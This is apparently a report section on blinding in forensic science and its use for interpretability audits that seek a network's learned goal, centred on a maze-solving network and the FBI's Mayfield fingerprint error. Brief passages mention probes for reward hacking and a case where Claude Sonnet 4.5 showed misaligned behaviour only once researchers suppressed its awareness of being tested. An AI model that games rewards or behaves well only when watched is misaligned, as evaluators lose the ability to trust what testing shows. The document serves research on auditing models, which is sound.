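# Blinding in forensic science, clinical trials and particle physics, and its use in testing interpretability claims about learned goals

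## What a claim about a network's learned goal is, and how knowing the answer can shape it

Blinding means withholding information that could sway a person's judgement until they have recorded that judgement. Forensic laboratories, clinical trials and particle physics each have their own forms of blinding, for much the same reason. Even competent, honest people are more likely to find an answer when they expect it. The same problem arises in interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the inside of trained neural networks. Interpretability researchers sometimes claim to have found the goal a network learned in training, and they usually knew or suspected that goal before they looked.

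Designers choose what to reward rather than writing a goal into the network. Training then adjusts the network's parameters until it reliably earns the reward. The goal the trained network pursues is its learned goal, which may differ from the one the designers intended. A proxy goal is a learned goal that coincided with the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere. An interpretability audit examines a network's internals, and often its behaviour, to establish its learned goal.

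AI companies now put this kind of work to practical use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved from trying to explain networks completely, component by component, to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team inspects models' internal activity for problems that their written reasoning does not reveal, investigates why models have misbehaved, and tries to anticipate how training will shape later ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team. An investigation of misbehaviour starts from a known incident, so the investigator knows what the model did, and may well have a theory about why, before examining its internal activity.

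### The tools

When a network processes an input, each of its layers computes a set of numbers called activations. These change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Anyone with access to the network can print the activations, but a person can learn very little from reading them directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a tool that turns activations into English sentences and used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

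A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the input or of the model's behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The researcher has to name the property before training the probe, so a probe can confirm a suspicion but will not find a property that nobody thought of.

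A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to split the original network's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. A person or another model names each feature only after training, by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and deciding what they have in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work instead with the original network's individual neurons, pointing out that sparse autoencoders and probes both need training of their own. But they too choose neurons by what makes them fire, and a person or a model still has to describe what that is.

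In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal value while the network runs and observes how its behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests until researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with awareness of being tested. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. Interventions give better evidence of cause than probes do, since a probe may pick up information that the network never uses, but the researcher still decides what to change and by how much.

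### The maze network

The difficulty is easier to see in a small network than in a large language model. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the inner workings of one of these networks. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each of these layers applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so a place inside the network corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. The network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the whole maze and selects one of five actions: a step in one of four directions, or no step.

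Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes for 200 million time steps with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. They trained fifteen such networks, placing the cheese for network *n* anywhere in the *n* × *n* squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with *n* = 5. During its training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region, so a mouse heading for the cheese would have behaved much like one heading for the corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

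Langosco and colleagues built the task to produce this kind of failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses its own version of the maze, credits the idea to Hubinger, who in 2019 proposed a navigation task with a location as the proxy. Anyone who knows this history already has two candidate goals in mind, the cheese and the corner, when they examine the network.

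### What would make the claim false

Suppose someone claims that this network's learned goal is to reach the top-right corner. That is a prediction about mazes the network was not trained on, and only about some of those. Where the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the mouse would take the same path for either goal. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. If the mouse regularly turns off towards the cheese there, the claim is false, and the mouse does so. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the 5,239 test runs they kept.

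Mini and colleagues made a different claim, that the network pursues several goals depending on context. This is harder to refute, because if "context" can mean anything, then wherever the mouse goes, cheese or corner, can be called its goal in that context. They made the claim testable by specifying the contexts with three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and the straight-line and maze-path distances from the decision square to the cheese. A logistic regression on these correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Using the distances therefore removes a little over a third of the errors, which is real support for the claim, but the regression still gets more than one run in six wrong.

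A claim about the network's internals also implies that certain components carry information about the target, and that changing them redirects the mouse accordingly. Halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (16×16 grids of activations) that seemed to track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the position of the cheese, a swap from a maze with its cheese in the same place should have no effect, while a swap from a maze with its cheese elsewhere should have a large one. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese positions matched and in 40 per cent when they differed. If the two figures had been equal, the claim would have failed. The 11 per cent, which should have been near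 zero, suggests that the channels also carry something else.

### Where prior knowledge enters an audit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides explaining a network into decomposing it into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. It also distinguishes research that starts with a component and looks for its role from research that starts with a role and looks for components that fill it. Someone who sets out to find "the cheese goal" is doing the second kind, and has already assumed part of the answer. Expecting a particular answer can also influence the research in smaller ways, and the maze study is a good place to look for these because the researchers recorded their choices.

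Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those whose cheese lay in the top-right 5×5 region. Both exclusions are sensible, but a decision square exists only relative to a pair of candidate goals, here the cheese and the corner. If the network had learned some further goal, the mazes that would best reveal it might have been among those discarded. The eleven factors they considered as predictors have the same limitation, since all of them involve the position of the cheese, the corner or the decision square. They kept three of the eleven because only those had coefficients whose signs stayed the same across 2,000 random splits of the data.

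Mini and colleagues picked eleven cheese-tracking channels by eye from the 128 in the layer they examined. They swapped in these channels' activations from a second maze and measured the average change in action probabilities over 30 mazes. As a control, they did the same with eleven other channels chosen at random. For the cheese-tracking channels, the change was 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same position in both mazes and 1.26 per cent when the second maze's cheese could be anywhere. For the random channels, it was 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The position of the cheese therefore affected the result for the chosen channels but apparently not for the random ones. However, the chosen channels had the larger effect even when the positions matched, and Mini and colleagues concede that they may have selected channels that simply have more influence on behaviour.

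*When to stop.* Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. An analyst who expected the goal to sit in one place might have stopped there, but Mini and colleagues went on to compare methods of steering. They scored each method by the probability of the steps along the direct path to a target, using a geometric mean so that long paths were not penalized for their length. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 scored 0.647 on average, and editing all eleven channels scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so they concluded that the network contains cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found.

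The name "tracks the position of the cheese" describes what an observer can see in a channel. The name "represents the goal" is an interpretation, and a person who is looking for goals will choose it sooner. In the maze study, researchers recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, which looks like the removal of a motive. However, adding the vector did not make the mouse any more likely to go for it, and subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from view. On that evidence, the vector has more to do with sight than with motivation, though in at least one maze the two effects differed.

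In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. A researcher who has those two goals in mind can easily treat such runs as noise, as the maze team did for a while. Someone without those expectations might have found them the most interesting runs.

Unless someone fixes in advance what counts as a match, the grade depends on who the grader is. Suppose the correct answer is "the top-right corner" and the analyst has written "it tends to go up and to the right unless cheese is close by". A grader who hopes the method works can call that a success, while a sceptic can call it a failure.

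### Three problems, and which of them blinding can address

Three things can go wrong at these points. The analyst may expect a particular answer. The analyst may try many analyses and choose among them after seeing the results. The method may also produce a plausible explanation whatever the network does.

Blinding directly counters the influence of an analyst's expectations. An analyst who does not know where the cheese was in training cannot be swayed by that knowledge to favour the corner as the network's goal. But some of the information that blinding hides is useful. The decision squares, for example, were a good idea that came from people who knew which two goals to set against each other. Researchers therefore have to decide which facts to withhold, and until when.

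Choosing among analyses can produce false findings even when the analyst has no expectation about the result. An analyst who tests all 128 channels for a link with a property that none of them carries, and who accepts any link that chance would produce only 5 per cent of the time, will accept 6.4 channels on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95^128, or about 99.9 per cent. Hiding the learned goal from this analyst would not help, but hiding the results would, if the analyst had to settle every choice on one set of mazes before seeing the results on another. Mini and colleagues did this in part. They tested their regressions on held-out mazes and found that their conclusions held on a fresh set of 10,000, but they tuned the strength of the channel-55 edit by hand, on a single maze, to make the steering work better.

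Blinding alone does not help when a method always produces a plausible explanation, because the blinded analyst receives the same explanation as everyone else. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built raises this concern. It produces a description for any activation, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation, but does not directly reward faithfulness. The descriptions did become more informative during training, but the researchers still needed to check their audit findings by independent methods, and they did so. A more general check is to apply the method to networks that lack the goal in question or have not been trained, since researchers have obtained convincing explanations even from networks with random parameters. Blinding is useful in this check because the comparison means little if the analyst knows which network is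 which.

### Four roles

Hiding information requires dividing the work among several roles. The *trainer* makes the network and knows what it was rewarded for. The *key holder* knows the answer and takes no part in the analysis. The *analyst* examines the network and commits to a written answer, and the *grader* compares that answer with the key. The trainer can also be the key holder if they stay away from the analyst. The analyst should not also be the grader, and the grader should preferably not know which analyst or method produced the answer.

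In the maze study, the trainers and the analysts were different people, but the analysts were not blind, since they had chosen the network because they knew it failed in an interesting way. The study also had no key holder or independent grader, and it is hard to say what a key could have contained. Langosco and colleagues knew where the cheese had been in training, but that did not tell them what the network had learned from it. Researchers use planted models, networks deliberately trained to have a known behaviour or goal, mainly to supply this missing key. Even then, the key records only what the trainer meant to instil, and the trainer has to confirm from the model's behaviour that the training worked before anyone can grade an answer against the key.

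## Sequential unmasking in fingerprint and DNA comparison

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a partial fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. Eight days after the attack, the FBI Laboratory identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Spanish police reported in April that their comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield went free the next day. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006) reconstructs how the error happened.

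Examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged mark left at a scene, with known prints taken under controlled conditions. The FBI examiner first marked seven details in the latent print, places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and searched a database covering more than 47 million people for similar prints. Mayfield's was among the candidates. After seeing it, the examiner reinterpreted five of the seven details, changing three splits to endings and one ending to a split, and moving one ending down by a ridge. Every change brought the examiner's reading of the latent print closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's prints later showed that the examiner had been right the first time about four of the five, according to the Inspector General's chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*.

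The examiner's final chart listed 15 matching details. Ten were real features of the latent print, and by an extraordinary coincidence both men's fingers had similar features in those places. The other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and none of them was among the seven details the examiner had marked before seeing Mayfield's print. The Inspector General concluded that the examiner had reasoned backwards, finding features in the blurred print because the clear one suggested them. The examiner also started looking for very fine details, such as pores, only after the comparison had begun, and none of those he relied on matched Daoud's finger. Bias was only part of the cause. The ten shared details misled three FBI examiners and a court-appointed outside expert, and backward reasoning then led the FBI to call a close resemblance a "100% identification".

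*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) lists the examiners' knowledge that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list among the biasing influences. But the Inspector General found that the examiners knew nothing of his religion or background when they made the first identification. They learned of these later, and the knowledge probably made them slower to reconsider. Hiding the case file would therefore not have prevented the original error. Mayfield's own fingerprint misled them, and an examiner cannot compare two prints without seeing both. A laboratory can, however, control when the examiner sees the second one.

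### Experiments on context

In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) gave six working fingerprint examiners eight pairs of prints each that they had already judged in casework, four as matches and four as exclusions. The examiners were not told that they had judged the prints before. Half of the pairs came with a detail that pointed away from the earlier decision, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners reversed four of their 24 decisions on pairs with added context (17 per cent) and two of the 24 on pairs without it (8 per cent). Some inconsistency is normal, and in another study that Quigley-McBride and colleagues describe, fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10 per cent of the time. The difference between Dror and Charlton's two conditions was only two reversals, which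 chance could easily produce.

A companion study from the same year used a stronger suggestion. Dror, Charlton and Péron gave each of five experts a pair of fingerprints that the expert had previously called a match, and said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Four of the five no longer called it a match. The effect was large, but the sample was tiny and the cue was much blunter than those in most casework.

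Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, used a DNA mixture from a real gang rape case. The original analysts, who knew that one of the assailants had testified against the others, concluded that a particular suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion. This suggests that context influenced the original analysts, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment, since they may also have differed from the 17 in training and laboratory rules. The 17 analysts reached three different conclusions from the same data without any context, so the data were ambiguous enough that expectations could affect the interpretation.

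Cooper and Meterko (2019) reviewed 29 such studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Information about the suspect or the crime affected conclusions in 9 of the 11 studies that tested it, and knowledge of an earlier examiner's decision did so in all four that tested it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) extends the finding to faces. Participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, and rated a candidate as more similar when that person was randomly labelled as having a record of similar crimes or a high similarity score from facial recognition software. None of the candidates was the perpetrator, yet 57 per cent of participants picked one in the task with criminal records and 74 per cent did in the task with scores.

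*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed a procedure to control what DNA analysts know and when. The main objections came in an exchange of letters. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied that nobody knew how often contextual bias occurred in DNA work, so nobody could tell whether the procedure helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner, reviewed the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited. Several had tested students, and the two with practising fingerprint examiners had five and six participants. Studies of 180 mental health experts and of 48 forensic science students working on fingerprints had found no significant bias. Ostrum also noted that the experts in Dror and Charlton's experiment mostly moved away from matches, reversing 5 of 24 past matches but only 1 of 24 past exclusions. One would not expect this pattern if context led to wrongful convictions.

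Krane and colleagues replied that some of the "students" were qualified. Of the twelve in an early handwriting study, four were document examiners whom courts had accepted as experts, and the other eight had finished their training. They added that police mostly submit evidence they think incriminating, so the usual pressure is towards a match, and that wrongful exclusions are errors too. They also calculated a false-positive rate of 1 in 48, or about 2 per cent, from the single reversed exclusion. This last argument is weak, because only the 24 past exclusions could have turned into false matches. The rate is therefore 1 in 24, and with so few cases the true figure could lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 21 per cent. Ostrum was right that the experiments do not measure how common the problem is, but they do establish that it can happen to competent people, which may be enough to justify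 an inexpensive precaution.

Others argue that context makes decisions more accurate. A detective who combines a poor fingerprint with a confession may well be right more often than one who uses the fingerprint alone. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a reply by William Thompson. He modelled the process and found that examiners who lower their threshold for a match because of irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. Also, if the confession has already influenced the fingerprint result, a jury that hears both will count the confession twice, because it will treat the two as independent evidence.

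### The procedure and its revisions

A DNA profile lists the variants, called alleles, that a sample contains at certain places in the genome. A crime sample may mix several people's DNA, and when there is very little of it some alleles may fail to show up. The analyst has to decide which faint signals are real and which alleles may be missing, and a suspect's profile reveals which decisions would produce a match. Krane and colleagues therefore set out a fixed order of work:

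1. A case manager who knows the facts decides what to test and how, and passes on only the results for the crime sample.
2. The analyst records the alleles present, the number of contributors and the chance that some alleles are missing, and lists which alleles would include or exclude a person.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and records a revised list for the unknown contributor.
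4. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit that list are in the relevant populations.
5. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile and check it against the list.

The fourth step sets the strength of a match as evidence before anyone knows whether there is one, by calculating the frequency first. A match is weak evidence if a tenth of the population would also match, and an analyst who already has a suspect can adjust the list until that person fits.

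Under this first version, an analyst could revise the reading of the crime sample after seeing the suspect's profile, provided the revision was documented. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too loose, because a documented change may be just as biased as an undocumented one. A ban on changes would be too strict, since the second sample sometimes exposes an honest mistake in reading the first. Their version, Linear Sequential Unmasking, restricts the changes. They suggest that a laboratory could cap the share of the original analysis that an examiner may alter, or let examiners add features but not remove any. It could also have examiners state their confidence in each feature at the outset. An examiner could then revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but reversing a confident one would need a blind review by a colleague or would not be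 allowed.

The Mayfield case is a useful test of these rules. The examiner altered five of seven marked details, which almost any cap on changes would have prevented. The rule that permits additions but not removals would have worked less well, because it would have allowed the five extra features that Mayfield's print suggested. Confidence statements might have helped the most. The Inspector General judged all five to be ambiguous or blurred at best, so an examiner who had rated the clarity of those areas beforehand would have found it hard to rely on them afterwards. Dror and colleagues also recommend that, if an examiner is unsure about much of a print, several examiners analyse it independently and then agree on a reading before the comparison begins.

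Both versions assume a comparison between two samples. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka extended the method to tasks that don't involve one, such as pathology or crime scene investigation. Their version, LSU-Expanded, orders all the information in a case by three criteria, which Quigley-McBride and colleagues define. *Biasing power* is how strongly an item pushes the analyst towards a particular conclusion. *Objectivity* is how consistently different people would interpret the item. *Relevance* is how essential the item is to the task. The analyst starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) gives the example of a pathologist, who should examine the body before anything else.

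Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5 and rated some common items. The crime sample and a suspect's sample are both fully relevant, but the crime sample gets 1 for biasing power and the suspect's gets 4, so the suspect's sample comes late. A confession gets 5 for both biasing power and irrelevance, so the person comparing fingerprints should never hear of it. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, informed by experiments, and another laboratory could reasonably choose others.

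One of the developers of sequential unmasking has objected to calling it blinding, in a commentary on Lockhart and Satya-Murti's *Diagnosing Crime and Diagnosing Disease*. The objection has some force, because the analyst eventually sees everything relevant. This report still treats sequential unmasking as a form of blinding, in which the analyst receives information on a schedule.

### What laboratories found

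By 2011 the FBI Laboratory had adopted the core of the method, partly in response to the Mayfield findings. The Inspector General reported in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) that the Laboratory required examiners to complete and document their analysis of a latent print before viewing any known print. The Inspector General examined whether the Laboratory had changed its procedures, which is easier to establish than whether it now makes fewer errors.

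Adoption has been slow elsewhere. The US Justice Department noted in *Costa Rica* (2025) that very few laboratories had implemented significant measures against bias. With the department's support, Costa Rica's forensic science department tried Linear Sequential Unmasking in its questioned-documents section, together with staff training and blind proficiency tests, and now treats the pilot as the basis for wider use. In *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025) propose the expanded version of the method for psychiatric and psychological assessments, where evaluators must draw on far more varied records.

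The clearest result from real casework comes from a European study of firearms cases, reported in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026). The odds that a second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second did not know the first one's conclusion. The gap was wider when the first examiner had the higher professional status. Nobody knew the true answer in these cases, so the study cannot show whether the additional disagreements corrected errors. Still, the finding partly answers the complaint about artificial settings, and it fits the Mayfield case, where both FBI examiners who checked the identification knew their colleague's conclusion.

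Krane and colleagues wrote in 2009 that sequential unmasking costs virtually nothing. This is plausible for the reordering itself, since the analyst does the same tasks in a different sequence. Dror and colleagues expected confidence ratings to add a little work. The expense rises when a laboratory also separates roles and repeats examinations. One police fingerprint service uses up to eight independent examiners on a single mark, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. Forensic Science SA, an Australian laboratory, assessed the risk of bias across its disciplines and saw limited benefit in adding to the measures it already had. Its account, *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science*, also notes that the effect of such measures on efficiency has varied between laboratories. This expense depends on how many people a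 laboratory can spare, so a small one may sensibly adopt the ordering and leave out the repeated examinations.

### Line-ups

Sequential unmasking keeps the suspect's sample from influencing how the examiner reads the crime sample, but in the last step the examiner still sees only one suspect's sample, and its presence in the file suggests that somebody thinks the suspect is guilty. A line-up, which psychologists call the filler-control method, removes that suggestion. The examiner receives the suspect's sample among several decoys from people who cannot be the source, and has to say which, if any, matches.

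With one suspect and five decoys, an examiner who guesses will pick a decoy five times out of six, and the laboratory will know at once that the answer is wrong. The laboratory can also use these known errors to estimate how often examiners wrongly pick an innocent suspect, which it cannot observe directly. If the suspect is innocent and resembles the crime sample no more than the decoys do, wrong choices should fall on each of the six equally often. The laboratory should therefore expect about one wrong choice of an innocent suspect for every five wrong choices of a decoy. Ordinary casework does not allow this estimate, because a false match looks just like a true one.

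In Miller's 1984 handwriting study, mentioned above, six examiners compared forged cheques with samples from a single suspect after hearing incriminating details. Four wrongly identified the suspect, one was undecided and one got it right. Six others received a line-up of samples from three people and no case details, and all six were right. The study cannot show whether the line-up or the lack of case details made the difference, because both changed together. In 1987 Miller had 14 trained students compare human hairs. They made false matches in about 30 per cent of conventional comparisons and about 4 per cent of line-ups.

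Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the biasing power of a line-up at 2, against 4 for a suspect's sample alone. They attribute the improvement to examiners becoming more conservative. An examiner who declares fewer matches overall will make fewer false ones but may also miss more true ones, without being any better at telling the two apart.

Line-ups also depend on well-chosen decoys. The list of candidates from the database search in the Mayfield case did not work as a line-up, because nobody knew in advance that any of the candidates was innocent, so choosing the wrong one did not reveal an error. Decoys picked at random would not have helped much either. The search had found Mayfield because his print was among the closest in a very large collection, so it would have stood out among the prints of five ordinary people. The decoys would have had to come from an equally thorough search.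 The FBI Laboratory told the Inspector General that it would include decoy non-matches in its blind verifications, where the second examiner would otherwise expect every pair to match.

### A version for the maze network

In an audit of the maze network, the network's internals correspond to the latent print, and the suspected goal (the cheese or the top-right corner) corresponds to the suspect's print. Under sequential unmasking, the key holder would release information in stages, and the analyst would submit a dated record at the end of each stage.

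| Stage | What the analyst sees | What the analyst records before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first half of the network, and its activations on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere | What each channel responds to, with a confidence rating; possible goals; for each goal, a result that would rule it out |
| 2 | The whole network and its behaviour on half of the mazes | The best-supported goal; predictions for the other half; every change to the first record, with a reason |
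| 3 | The training set-up, including where the cheese was | A revised goal, with changes marked |
| 4 | The goal that others suspect | A final answer, and whether it differs from the earlier ones |

The order follows the three criteria of the expanded method. Behaviour is objective and highly relevant, but it draws attention to the goals the mouse appears to pursue. The training set-up is equally objective but more biasing, because anyone who learns that the cheese was always near the top-right corner will immediately think of the corner. The suspected goal comes last because it is someone else's conclusion and the analyst does not need it to describe a channel.

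The analyst gets only half of the network at first because a person with all the parameters could run it and watch the mouse. The channels that appear to track the cheese lie halfway through the network, so the analyst could find them at stage 1. But whatever makes the mouse head for the corner may lie deeper, so finding no trace of a corner goal at this stage doesn't show that the network lacks one.

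Stage 1 should include the mazes without a decision square, which the maze team discarded, because leaving them out would reveal which two goals the analyst should consider. An analyst who thinks of those goals unaided can design mazes with a decision square at stage 2, and loses little by waiting.

The confidence rule suits this work better than a cap on later changes. Interventions at stage 2 will correct many descriptions for good reasons, and a cap would penalize the analyst for learning from them. But if the analyst confidently described a channel as tracking walls, then relabelled it as tracking the corner after reading about the training set-up, a second analyst who has not seen the set-up should examine the channel afresh. The grader should mark all four records. If the corner appears only in the third record, the analyst probably inferred it from the training set-up, and the audit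 has shown little about what the internals alone can reveal.

The task cannot be hidden at any stage, because the network's inputs are pictures of a mouse and a piece of cheese in a maze. An analyst who sees them will suspect that the cheese is the goal. Without the pictures, the analyst would have no way to find out what the network's activations respond to. Replacing the cheese with a neutral symbol might change how the network behaves, because the network was not trained on such inputs. The procedure therefore protects a claim about the corner much better than one about the cheese, and an analyst who names the cheese at stage 1 deserves little credit.

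Even the corner can be hidden only from analysts who do not know the published work. The key holder could pick one of Langosco and colleagues' fifteen networks at random, but that would hide only the size of the top-right region that held the cheese. To hide the corner, the trainer would have to train new networks, say one for each of the four corners and one with the cheese placed anywhere, and the key holder would pick from those. This is the principle of the line-up, which auditors of language models have applied to whole models. An analyst who guessed among the five networks would be right one time in five, so a single correct answer would be weak evidence. The chance of guessing correctly on three independent draws would be 1 in 125.

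## Blind proficiency tests at the Houston crime laboratory

A laboratory can learn how often its examiners are wrong by giving them cases with known answers. Accredited forensic laboratories must do this regularly, and they call it proficiency testing. The examiners almost always know they are taking a test. In a 2014 survey cited by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, 98 per cent of laboratories ran some kind of proficiency test, but only 10 per cent ran blind ones, which look like ordinary cases. The share running blind tests had not changed in a decade.

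People who know they are being tested may work differently. When the US Centers for Disease Control gave clinical laboratories both announced and blind tests, most had perfect scores on the announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the blind ones. Laboratories had given the announced samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory for a second opinion.

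Announced tests also tend to be easy. Error rates on the firearms tests sold by Collaborative Testing Services, a major vendor, are generally 1 per cent or less, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier, according to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. But an announced test can make examiners look worse than they are. In 2023 the same vendor sent out three bullets from one gun for comparison with bullets from another gun of the same brand. Of the 840 answers, 161 (19 per cent) were false matches. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet had to match, partly because of the test's format. A laboratory needs blind tests to find out whether its announced tests overstate or understate its error rate.

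### How a mock case enters the queue

The Houston Forensic Science Center works mainly for the Houston police but is a separate public corporation with its own board. In September 2015 it began slipping mock cases into the work of its toxicology section, and by 2018 it was doing so in six disciplines, with a target of 5 per cent of each section's monthly cases. The analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are mock. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure in detail.

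A Quality Division, separate from the analysts' sections, runs the programme and reports directly to senior management. Its staff invent a suspect with an online name generator, pick an address from a map and get a real police case number from around the date of the supposed offence. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the vendor's label and put the tubes in the kit the police use. For a fingerprint case, volunteers handle objects such as tools and drink cans, and the laboratory enters the volunteers' prints in the local fingerprint database under false names.

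The mock evidence then goes to the police property room, where it receives a police barcode, and returns to the laboratory like any other item. The request for analysis carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to its use. The Quality Division tells the officer about each test so that the officer will recognize the case if an analyst calls with a question.

The blind tests would not work if analysts could freely read police files and talk to investigators, so in 2015 the laboratory also set up a division of case managers. They collect the evidence, distribute it to the sections and answer most questions from the police, passing technical questions to a section manager rather than to the analyst. Toxicology analysts, who could once read the whole police file, now receive barcoded tubes and the type of offence. DNA analysts still see more, since they may need to know which part of a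 garment to test. The case managers do the job that Krane and colleagues proposed for them in sequential unmasking, and they also keep analysts from knowing which cases are tests.

### Which tests the analysts recognised

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the Quality Division submitted 973 samples. The analysts completed 901 of them in that period and recognised 51 as tests. Forty of the 901 should not count as hidden tests, because the examiners knew they were taking part. These were blind verifications, in which a second firearms examiner repeats an examination without seeing the first one's conclusions. Excluding these 40, the analysts recognised 51 of 861, or 5.9 per cent.

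The rate varied widely between sections. Analysts recognised 31 of 284 drug samples and 3 of 25 firearms cases as tests, but only 13 of 381 toxicology samples and 1 of 107 fingerprint comparisons. Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on the forms was neater than a police officer's, so Quality Division staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Two drug analysts who worked near each other noticed that their samples had almost identical spectra. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own reference collection, and another thought the fired evidence looked "too clean". A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold it. Another examiner correctly identified a test after saying that the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

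An analyst who correctly reports a test receives a coffee shop gift card, and one who reports a real case as a test pays a dollar. Analysts must explain what made them suspicious, and the Quality Division uses their explanations to improve later tests. Hundl and colleagues concede that the reward made analysts unusually alert to the programme. It was still sensible, because if an analyst recognises a test and doesn't report it, the laboratory wrongly believes the result is blind. The count of 51 includes only reported tests, so analysts may have recognised others.

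### What went wrong

All 901 results were satisfactory by the laboratory's standards, but the review found mistakes in the work behind two of them. In one, a digital analyst captured only parts of some text messages, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions. In the other, a drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing. They went ahead with the drug analysis, which ruled out the fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third check. An announced drugs test would probably not have included the box, whereas blind tests cover the whole route from the property room to the report. These two mistakes may be the most useful thing the programme found in its first three years.

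Recording only passes and failures can also hide a small, consistent error. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reported results for 317 blind blood samples. All 89 without alcohol tested negative. The 228 with alcohol measured, on average, between 0.4 and 6.3 per cent below their targets, within the measurement uncertainty of about 9 per cent. But every sample with a target of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual legal limit for American drivers, measured between 0.073 and 0.078. A driver exactly at the limit would probably have received a result slightly below it.

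### The firearms results

A firearms examiner looks at two bullets or cartridge cases through a comparison microscope and judges whether the same gun fired them. This is closer to an interpretability analyst's work than blood alcohol testing, where an instrument takes the measurement. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, reported 51 mock cases that 11 examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners made 570 determinations, of which the laboratory excluded 12 because it could no longer tell which gun had fired the bullets. It had marked its bullets with invisible ink, but on some the ink had rubbed off or had never been applied.

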